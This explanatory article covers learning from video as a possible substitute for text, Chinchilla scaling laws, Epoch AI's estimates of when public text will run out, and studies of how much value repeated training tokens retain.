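# Video as training data for learning how the physical world behaves, and the claim that text is running out

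## How models learn from text and from video

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting each next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. These models have improved as developers trained them on more text and with more computation, so a shortage of text could limit further progress. One popular proposal is to train models on video if text runs short. Decades of footage show people pouring, stacking, dropping and breaking things, and a model that learned to predict such footage might learn how the physical world behaves, which writing describes only in part.

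That proposal combines two claims. The first is that developers have nearly used up the good text, and the second is that video can replace text and teach physical dynamics that text cannot. People often treat them as one, as *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does at the start, but neither implies the other, so each needs its own evidence. Even if text runs out next year, video might be a poor substitute, since footage of waterfalls does little to help a model that needs to learn contract law, and developers might do better by reusing the text they have. Video could also be the only good way to learn how a sheet of paper falls, even if text stays plentiful for fifty years, because no amount of prose about falling paper may be enough to teach it.

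### Predicting the next token

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of one exercise repeated trillions of times. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. For example, if the text is "He dropped the glass and it broke", the penalty for the last word is 0.69 if the model gave "broke" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The average penalty is called the loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) to reduce the loss.

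Nobody has to label the text, because the words the model must predict are already in it. Training reinforces whatever improves those predictions. Knowing that glass is brittle can help the model complete a sentence about glass, but so can having seen the same phrase many times, and the loss is the same either way.

### Three ways to learn from video

Video has no words to split on, so developers split it into patches, which are small blocks of pixels that often span a couple of frames, and use these as tokens. Developers differ in what they train the model to predict.

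The most direct choice is to generate the frames. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, treat continuing a video as the direct counterpart of continuing a text. Some systems turn video into discrete tokens and predict them in sequence, as language models do with text. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes one such system, GAIA-1, which models driving scenes. Others are video diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes how its video generator Sora was trained. One network compresses the video, which is then represented as a grid of patches. Noise is added to the patches, and the model is trained to recover the clean ones from the noisy ones and a text prompt.

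This objective rewards a model for matching every part of the recording. A patch of rustling leaves counts as much as a patch with a ball in it, and learning physics helps only where it improves the picture. OpenAI nonetheless called scaling such models a promising path to "general purpose simulators of the physical world", while conceding that Sora got basic interactions such as shattering glass wrong.

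The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from video without having to generate a picture. An encoder turns the visible part of a clip into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise its patches, and a predictor estimates the features of the parts hidden during training. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Their loss is the absolute difference between the predicted features and the features that a second copy of the encoder computes from the whole clip. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same features. To prevent this, the second copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's past weights, and the loss never adjusts them directly.

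JEPA is attractive because it lets the model ignore unpredictable details. Assran and colleagues argue that a model that must draw a field uses capacity on the exact position of each blade of grass, which no one can predict, whereas a JEPA can discard that detail and keep the path of a moving object. That is plausible, but the loss rewards any feature that is predictable from the rest of the clip, including a motionless wall. Only tests can show whether the features that remain include the physically important ones, and those tests must be indirect because the model doesn't produce images.

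The remaining approach pairs frames with something else, either captions or actions. Vision-language models take in images or video and answer in text. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, point out that such models learn mainly from text, meet video afterwards, and have no objective that involves predicting video at all. Their loss counts words. How the ball rolled matters to it only if the caption mentions the rolling. (Captions can also serve a generator. OpenAI had a captioning model describe every video in Sora's training set, but there the caption was the input and the frames were still the target.)

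Pairing video with actions changes the training task more. Assran and colleagues froze their trained encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, together with the arms' movements. The predictor has to predict the features of the next frame from the frames so far and an action, so its loss depends on how well it predicts the action's consequences. A world model is a model that predicts how a scene will change, often given an action.

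Internet video shows what happened but doesn't record the actions that caused it. *PhiZero* (2026) reviews one workaround, which is to infer these hidden actions from the changes between frames. The model learns its own code for whatever caused each change, and anyone who wants a robot to use that code still has to map it to motor commands.

### Scaling laws and the 20-token rule

The worry about running out of text comes largely from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text at DeepMind:

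L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because language itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added when a model is too small to hold all the patterns, and B/D^b is the loss added by having too little data. Training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is about 6 × N × D. Running each token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes four more.

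With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it is best to increase model size and training tokens in equal proportion, which came to about 20 tokens per parameter at the sizes they studied. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute to train four times as many parameters on about a quarter of the text.

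The Chinchilla finding implies that the need for text grows much faster with compute than earlier advice suggested. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new compute into model size, with only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for about three times as much text under their policy, but ten times as much under the Chinchilla policy. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21 trillion tokens for a model of a trillion parameters and 216 trillion for one of ten trillion. Other studies have estimated whether that much public text exists.

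Here is the formula at work on a model of 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 2×10^12, or 1.2×10^24 FLOP. For the constants it is better not to use the original ones. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the paper's other two methods, and the corrected ones imply about 20. With E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, the size term comes to 0.072 and the data term to 0.066, for a loss of about 1.96. Splitting the same compute differently gives this:

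| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 20 trillion | 2,000 | 2.01 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 200 billion | 0.2 | 2.00 |

Differences in loss as small as these can accompany large differences in ability. Calculated with the same constants, the losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differ by less than 0.03, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects.

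The formula also shows how a shortage of text would limit a model. If the data stays at 2 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the size term shrinks toward zero but the data term stays the same, so the loss can never fall below 1.88. That rules out nearly half of the possible improvement from 1.96 to the floor of 1.82. These figures assume that the model reads the text only once. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, stress that the formula treats every token as unique, so it cannot describe what happens when a developer trains on the same text again.

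Researchers disagree about how far to trust the number 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, refitted the formula under three readings, and got about 20 each time. But they kept the formula's additive form, which Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Skaling*. In that form, extra data helps a small model exactly as much as it helps a large one. Across two large sets of training runs, they found that size and data reinforce each other, and that the additive formula is off by several percent when the two are badly out of balance. The whole spread in the table above is under 3%, so its outer rows show at best the direction of the effect. The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out five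 runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were far higher than the formula predicts.

At the compute budgets of the largest current models, the two formulas give recommended ratios that differ a hundredfold, and Videau and colleagues report that their formula follows the measured optimum more closely. Equal growth of model size and data has better support than any particular ratio. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds equal growth in both the Chinchilla runs and a later, independent set.

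Developers often ignore the ratio, with good reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may prefer to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests. Demand for text is therefore higher than the rule implies.

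None of these constants carry over to video. Even the meaning of D changes, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, which argues that data for a world model should be measured by its coverage of situations, actions, viewpoints and rare events. A thousand hours of video from a camera pointed at an empty car park contain many tokens but provide very little of this coverage.

### Four meanings of "physical understanding"

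People who say that a model understands physics may mean any of four things, and different experiments measure each. For example, a model might answer a question about what will happen if a cup near the edge of a table slides further. It might detect that something is wrong when the cup slides off and hangs in the air. It might predict the fall from only the first frames of a video. Or it might control a robot arm that moves the cup away from the edge.

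Assran and colleagues joined their video encoder to a language model and scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. This was the best result among models of about 8 billion parameters. The benchmark checks only whether the answers are correct, and the language model already had knowledge of its own, so the score alone does not measure how much the video contributed.

Researchers test whether a model can detect impossible events using the violation-of-expectation method, which comes from studies of infants. Garrido and colleagues showed models pairs of clips that differ in one event. In the impossible clip, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. A video-prediction model receives the first frames and predicts what follows. Its prediction error is the measure of surprise, and should be higher for the impossible clip. The test requires no language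 or planning, and a model may distinguish a right continuation from a wrong one without being able to produce the right one itself. Vision-language models output only text, so Garrido and colleagues had to ask them which clip was impossible. The study therefore used prediction error for some models and text answers for others, even though the clips were the same.

The videos a model generates are evidence of how well it predicts physical events. To test matters such as buoyancy and how objects fall through air, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, collected twelve videos per task, and judged for themselves whether each had succeeded. They took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is a low standard for physics because a model can meet it while getting eleven of the twelve videos wrong. A language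 model also rewrote the prompts before Veo received them, so some of the solutions may have come from what that model learned from text. The researchers checked a few key tasks and found that a language model alone could not reliably solve them from the image.

Testing whether a model can act requires a robot, or at least a simulator that responds to its actions. Wiedemer and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean changes to a pictured scene, and they tested no robots. Assran and colleagues tested robot arms in two laboratories, where the arms picked up and placed objects to match a goal image. Their success is weaker evidence of good prediction than it looks, because the system looks again and makes a new plan after each move. A model whose predictions become inaccurate after a second or two can therefore still complete the task.

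## Estimates of how much text is left

The largest text datasets with a published size in 2024 held 12 to 15 trillion tokens, far short of the 216 trillion that a model of ten trillion parameters would need under the Chinchilla rule. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), written at the research institute Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt to estimate whether the web can supply the difference. The figures below come from the heavily revised June 2024 version unless the text mentions the original. The model behind these figures is simple enough to check by hand.

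### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many pages Google has indexed. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of cleaned web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears in one sample page out of a thousand, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

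The next two numbers come with less doubt. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, and a token takes up about four bytes. So:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's own median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation with a range for each input instead of a single value, including 2 to 5 bytes per token. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2. Dividing by 3.2 instead of 4 gives about 550 trillion, so the difference in bytes per token probably explains most of the gap.

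The number of web pages is the least certain part of the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues took their result counts from Google's API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page, and it isn't obvious which number is right. The share of pages in English is also uncertain. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one survey estimates that only 20% of the web is. If the survey is right, the true total could be 2.25 times larger.

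Two other estimates put rough limits on the size of the indexed web. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens, so the indexed web must be at least that large. For an upper limit, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that figure by the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, much of it on platforms that search engines can't reach. The estimate of 510 trillion falls between these limits, but they differ by a factor of 24, so they constrain it only loosely.

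### From raw text to useful text

Most of those tokens are poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues admit that "quality" has no standard measure, so they call one dataset better than another if training on the same amount of it produces a better model. To estimate the usable share of web text, they looked at how much text researchers could discard before their models got worse. In the most drastic case, Marion and colleagues (2023) kept 20% of a Common Crawl sample after ordinary filtering, then used a language model's perplexity scores to discard half of that. Training on the remaining 10% of the sample gave the best results. From this and similar work, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of web text is usable after duplicates are removed. Taking 20% as the middle value leaves about 100 trillion tokens.

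Villalobos and colleagues then raised the estimate to account for repetition, since a model can learn from the same text more than once, though it learns less on each pass. Experiments suggest that repetition can make a dataset equivalent to one at most 3 to 15 times its size. They capped the multiplier at 5, because approaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make. Multiplying 100 trillion by three or four gives 300 to 400 trillion tokens, which they call the effective stock. The summary Epoch AI published with the revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper uses about 400 trillion for the point at which datasets catch up with the stock.

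The web holds more text than the estimate of 300 trillion tokens, but only about 100 trillion tokens of it are both distinct and good.

### How fast developers use it

To estimate demand for text, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training dataset sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Dataset size grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 3.0. They took 10 trillion tokens as the typical size of the largest datasets in 2024.

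A trend like that can't continue forever, because training on more text takes more compute, and chips, electricity and money limit compute. A second projection therefore starts from forecasts of training compute and converts them into tokens with the Chinchilla rule. It follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows. The combined forecast gives the two projections equal weight and puts an 80% probability on developers using the full effective stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

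The paper also states that a dataset of 4×10^14 tokens corresponds to about 5×10^28 FLOP. This is easy to verify. The formula for training compute and the Chinchilla rule together give:

tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6) = √(20 × 5×10^28 ÷ 6) ≈ 4.1×10^14

The claim that text is running out holds. Such a model would have 20 trillion parameters and need about a thousand times the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

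The wide uncertainty about the stock of text has a fairly small effect on the projected date. When demand grows 2.4 times a year, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters about as much. Going from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens takes a little over four years at the central rate, six at the low end of the interval and just over three at the high end. New writing barely delays the date, since Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock grows by no more than 10% a year. If developers stop enlarging their datasets, because they find a better use for the compute or because extra text stops being useful, the forecast fails and the text doesn't run out.

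Overtraining would bring the date forward. A developer who uses five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that overtraining by that much would use up the stock by 2027, at about 6×10^27 FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would have used it up by 2025. At that ratio, 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model of only 150 billion parameters would use 300 trillion tokens. Training it would take 2.7×10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

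Meta overtrained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, by a factor of nearly 100, and the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of about 11. Villalobos and colleagues note that developers usually overtrain their largest models less because of the expense, so the 2025 date was an extreme case.

### The forecast that expired

The original 2022 paper predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They had not run out by then, but one part of the forecast was less wrong than the other, so the new forecast shouldn't be dismissed just because the old one failed.

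It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. In 2024 the software company Databricks reportedly trained its DBRX model on 12 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Datasets had grown roughly as fast as predicted, but they passed the predicted limit, so the estimate of the limit was too low.

Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that good text came about equally from the web and from curated collections such as books and scientific papers, so the supply of curated text limited the total. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can produce better models than curated collections do, which raised their estimate of good text fivefold. Other experiments showed that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which added a further factor of two to five. The estimate rose from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion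 in two years. With training datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock thirty times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which explains nearly all of the shift in the projected date when text runs out, from 2024 to 2028.

The estimated stock of text therefore depends partly on what developers know how to use, and it could jump again. But another threefold increase would postpone the date when text runs out by only 15 months if the trend in dataset size continued.

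### Where the trend stands in 2026

The table below extends the trend from 10 trillion tokens in 2024. It compares each year's largest dataset with the roughly 100 trillion tokens of good, distinct text and with the effective stock of 300 trillion.

| Year | Largest dataset on trend | Share of good distinct text | Share of effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion | 10% | 3% |
| 2025 | 24 trillion | 24% | 8% |
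| 2026 | 58 trillion | 58% | 19% |
| 2027 | 138 trillion | more than all | 46% |
| 2028 | 332 trillion | more than all | more than all |

If the trend has held, the largest training runs of 2026 use nearly four times as much text as Llama 3 did. This is hard to check for the leading models. OpenAI and Google did not publish dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens for models of that size by assuming that the developers had followed the Chinchilla rule, so their estimate can't be used to test the trend. Developers have since become more secretive. Stefaan Verhulst, a data policy researcher, writes in Data Stewards (2026) that, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, developers of frontier models withhold their training datasets and even their parameter counts.

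Published counts can understate how much of the text stock a developer has used. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a chart based on Epoch AI's records, counts each token once, however often the model trains on it, while the effective stock is adjusted upward to account for repeated training. If a developer trained four times on 30 trillion distinct tokens, the chart would show 30 trillion. That looks like a tenth of the effective stock, but the developer would already have gained most of the benefit those tokens can give.

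The same mismatch affects the forecast. Its historical trend tracks the size of datasets, not the number of tokens processed in training, while the limit it is compared with includes repeated passes over the same text. This made little difference when most models were trained on their data only once or a few times, but it would matter more if developers came to depend on repetition.

### What running out would mean

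In the mildest case, developers would have trained on every good page at least once. The table suggests this happens during 2026 or 2027 if the trend holds, or in 2026 if only a tenth of the web is usable. Developers could still train on the same pages again, or build larger models on the same text for a while.

Text can also run out because its owners close it off. A website can block the programs that collect its pages, and a publisher can sue or demand payment for a licence. Verhulst argues that data holders are doing this, which he calls a "data winter", and that it mainly hurts people outside a few rich organisations. But he doesn't count the closed pages, and he criticises the AI Index for not measuring closures systematically. The Epoch AI model has no term for closures and counts any page Google has indexed as available.

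If blocks and licences closed off half of the usable text, the forecast date of full use would come about nine and a half months earlier. For a large company, then, closures alone look more like an added expense than a limit on training. But this calculation treats all usable text as interchangeable, and the owners of the best text have the most to gain from charging for it. Losing news archives while keeping comment sections would do more damage than losing the same number of tokens at random. Developers would still have the copies they collected before a crawler was blocked, although a court might order them to delete those.

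Text has also run out, in a sense, when adding more is no longer worthwhile. This has already happened for the worst text. Marion and colleagues' results suggest that once a developer has trained on the best tenth of a web sample, training on that tenth again helps at least as much as adding the other nine tenths. Adding good text also helps less as the dataset grows. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, going from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.007. Going from 150 trillion to 300 trillion lowers it by about 0.003 and requires finding and processing ten times as much new text. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it, and small differences in loss can matter, so they are better evidence that the benefit shrinks than of how much it shrinks.

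According to Verhulst, the AI Index reports that AI may now generate more than half of new online content. The figure is uncertain because it is hard to tell human from machine writing at that scale. Even if it is right, it hardly affects the forecast. The text that people wrote before chatbots still exists, and the stock was growing by at most 10% a year. Losing half of that growth makes little difference when demand more than doubles each year.

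AI-generated text mainly makes the supply of human writing harder to measure. A count based on Google's index includes pages whether people or AI wrote them, so repeating the count today could easily overstate that supply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, equal to nearly half the estimated stock of good, distinct text.

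### Text that isn't public

Search engines don't index most of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of this hidden text from a few large platforms. They estimated that Facebook's three billion users write about 10 trillion tokens of posts and comments a year, or roughly 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook receives 3.6% of web traffic, so if text is spread across the web in proportion to traffic, the total is about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit, which is public and served as a check. Their final estimate is the geometric mean, 760 trillion. The four results differ by a factor of 20, so the assumption about traffic is clearly poor, and they claim accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

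Private messages add at least as much. Meta's apps handled about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues put the accumulated total above 1,000 trillion tokens. (They seem to have made a slip here. A message of 5.66 words should be about 7 tokens, at their own rate of 0.8 words per token, but they used 4.5. Correcting it would raise the total by more than half.)

With all of this text included, the raw stock could reach 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using this text would push back the forecast date by about a year and a half, but they doubt that it will be used at scale. Training on private messages would gravely violate privacy and invite lawsuits. Social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages. The text is also split among rival companies, so no single developer could train on all of it.

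Commissioning new text is even less promising. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day of the year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At the trend's rate of growth, developers would use up that text within months. Villalobos and colleagues also concluded that the web doesn't have enough images or video to change the forecast much.

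### Where the talk of "peak data" comes from

People who say that text is running out often have no estimate of how much is left. Tong and colleagues base half of their case for training on images and video on the claim that high-quality text is finite and "approaching exhaustion". Their only source for this claim is an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

The reference combines details from two interviews with Sutskever. It names episode 38 of the podcast *No Priors* and gives the year as 2025. But AIPressRoom's newsletter entry *No Priors Ep. 39* numbers the episode 39 and introduces Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, a post he had left by 2025. The link in the reference leads to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Sutskever. Glasp's summary of that video, *How AI Shifts from Scaling to Research* (2025), dates it to 25 November 2025.

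In that conversation Sutskever told Patel that at some point "pre-training will run out of data", and he called the data "very clearly finite". He gave no date or quantity, so the interview does not support the claim of "approaching exhaustion". Just before, he had mentioned signs that Google's Gemini team had found a way to get more out of pretraining. He said the next step might be a different pretraining recipe, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts), "or maybe something else", but he did not include video in that list.

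Tong and colleagues may well be right that the largest models are running out of text, but their own experiments used only 520 billion text tokens, about half a percent of the estimated stock of good, distinct text.

Sutskever had made a similar point a year earlier. According to a blog post by the software company MindStudio, he told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that there is effectively only one internet, so data can't keep growing the way compute does. This is a good argument that the growth of data must stop at some point, but it can't be used to estimate when.

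The 2026 AI Index is almost certainly repeating Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, so it is probably not independent support. Verhulst quotes the Index as reporting concern among leading researchers about "peak data", and as citing projections that the supply could run out between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's forecast gives exactly the same window, and its data end in early 2024.

In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI systems. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to use up public text but to get around the shortage by training on synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data or getting more out of each token. They concede that their case for developers getting around it is mostly qualitative.

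## Experiments on getting more from the same text

Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens assumes that developers can usefully train on each good page several times. Whether they can, and whether they could stretch the text further, depends on how much a model learns from repeated tokens. Researchers study this by deliberately limiting a model's training text, then trying to compensate with extra passes, larger models or better training methods.

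### The law of repeated text

Until 2023, most developers trained large language models on their text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested the effect of repeating text by training more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model on a fixed set of web text and varied the number of epochs, or full passes through it, up to 1,500. For the same compute, up to four epochs on a smaller set gave nearly the same loss as one epoch on fresh text. After that, each epoch helped less, with worthwhile gains until about 16 epochs and none by about 40.

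They summarised this with a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − exp(−r/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Four epochs means three repeats. Since exp(−3/15) is 0.819, the bracket comes to 1 + 15 × 0.181, or 3.72. Four passes over a billion tokens are therefore worth about as much as one pass over 3.72 billion, which is 93% of what entirely fresh text would have given. The same calculation for other numbers of epochs gives:

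| Epochs | Worth in passes over fresh text | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.1% |

However long training goes on, the effective data can't exceed 16 times the original.

Reaching that limit takes a lot of compute. With 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times more parameters and epochs than the Chinchilla rule recommends for one pass, which took about 7,000 times as much compute. So a single pass leaves much of the text's value unused. They also found that scarce text can be stretched with less compute by mixing Python code into the training data, which worked as well as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

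### When repetition does harm

A model that trains on the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. The formula does not account for this and treats extra passes as never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting but removed most of the affected runs before fitting their formula, because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

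Lovelace and colleagues kept such runs and added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + r))^b + P × r × N/U

This formula counts repeated tokens in full as data, and its last term is a penalty for repetition. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, since a larger model memorises more easily. Under standard settings P is about 0.023. A model trained for four epochs with five distinct tokens per parameter processes 20 tokens per parameter in all, the Chinchilla ratio, and its penalty is 3 × 0.023 ÷ 5, or about 0.014. That is small enough to explain why repeating data for four epochs had seemed almost harmless. If the model has as many parameters as distinct tokens, the penalty for the same three repeats is about 0.07.

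Among their own runs with repetition, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, while the older effective-data formula explained 58%. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, the figures were 94% and 87%, so the older formula fits better across a wider range of models.

The two teams give opposite advice to a developer with more compute but no more text. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending most of the compute on extra epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model. When Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations on 500 million tokens, the larger model, with 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs of training, reached a perplexity of 17.7, while a model with 950 million parameters and seven epochs reached 19.3 (lower is better). They traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the older analysis, which came from another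 team's runs. Refitting the constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs reversed the older analysis's advice.

That explanation is good, but the largest direct comparison still favors training a smaller model for more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models on 25 billion distinct tokens, with over 400 times as much compute as in that test. The model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, had a loss of 2.359, slightly better than the 2.376 of the model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for 7.1 epochs. A difference of 0.017 between two runs is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason not to trust the reversed advice at large scale yet.

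Part of the confusion comes from differences in what each study holds fixed. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with single-pass runs of the same model to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss, without relying on a fitted formula. After four epochs on a billion distinct tokens, a model with 59 million parameters did as well as it would have on 3.4 billion fresh tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, the figure was 2.8 billion. A repeated token was therefore worth 81% of a fresh one for the smaller model and 59% for the larger one.

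The best number of epochs on those billion tokens fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. But when Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near 4 at every size. Developers of the largest models are closer to the situation with a fixed amount of text, because they can't enlarge the web to match the model. If they train larger models on the same text, they should expect to repeat it fewer times.

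Developers can repeat text more times when they train a model on more tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the total number of tokens processed and N is the number of parameters. That is four or five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. They trained without weight decay. Because weight decay reduces overfitting, developers who use it could probably repeat their text more often.

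The order of repetition also matters. Replaying each portion of the dataset many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, compared with going through the whole dataset before repeating it. That increase is more than 40 times the effect of shuffling the portions within each pass. Repetition also became harmful sooner for code than for books. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was well past its best loss, whereas one trained on books had not got worse.

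### One scarce source among many

Developers usually run short of only some kinds of text. They may have plenty of English web pages but little German, or plenty of general text but little advanced mathematics. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). In over 2,000 training runs, on models of 101 to 805 million parameters, they mixed a small dataset with text so plentiful that none of it had to repeat, and measured the loss on the scarce kind of text.

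Models could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before further passes stopped helping. For a model with 539 million parameters and only 50 million German tokens, the best training mix was 1.9% German, which meant roughly 20 passes through the German text over a run of about 54 billion tokens. Sedova and colleagues attribute this high tolerance for repetition to the steady supply of fresh English, which keeps the model from memorising the German.

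This result is more encouraging than the four-epoch rule for a developer who is short of good mathematical text. It doesn't extend to the web as a whole, because a developer who has used all the good text has no fresh text left to mix in.

Sedova and colleagues also tested whether repeating the best text works better than accepting somewhat worse text. They compared the top 1% of a web dataset, ranked by a quality filter, with larger selections. By 30 billion training tokens, a model trained on a selection from the top 10% had reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for a model trained on the top 1%, which had been repeated too many times. In shorter runs, a stricter filter did better. This complicates Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of usable text, because a developer who trains for longer should count more of the web as usable.

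### Stronger regularization and combined models

Regularization is any change to training that discourages memorising. Weight decay, the most common kind, pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, so the model keeps only patterns that the data reinforce often. Developers had mostly copied its strength, 0.1, from earlier models trained on each text once.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Their baseline, which repeated the text and used the best model size they found, reached a loss of 3.75 at best. They then tuned weight decay together with the other settings. The best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it they kept improving where the baseline had started to overfit. The trend suggested that the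 loss would approach 3.43 as model size grew without limit.

Combining models lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each from a different random start and with the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. The models make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Three models of 300 million parameters together had a lower loss than the 3.43 limit for a single model. With unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, the projected loss was 3.17.

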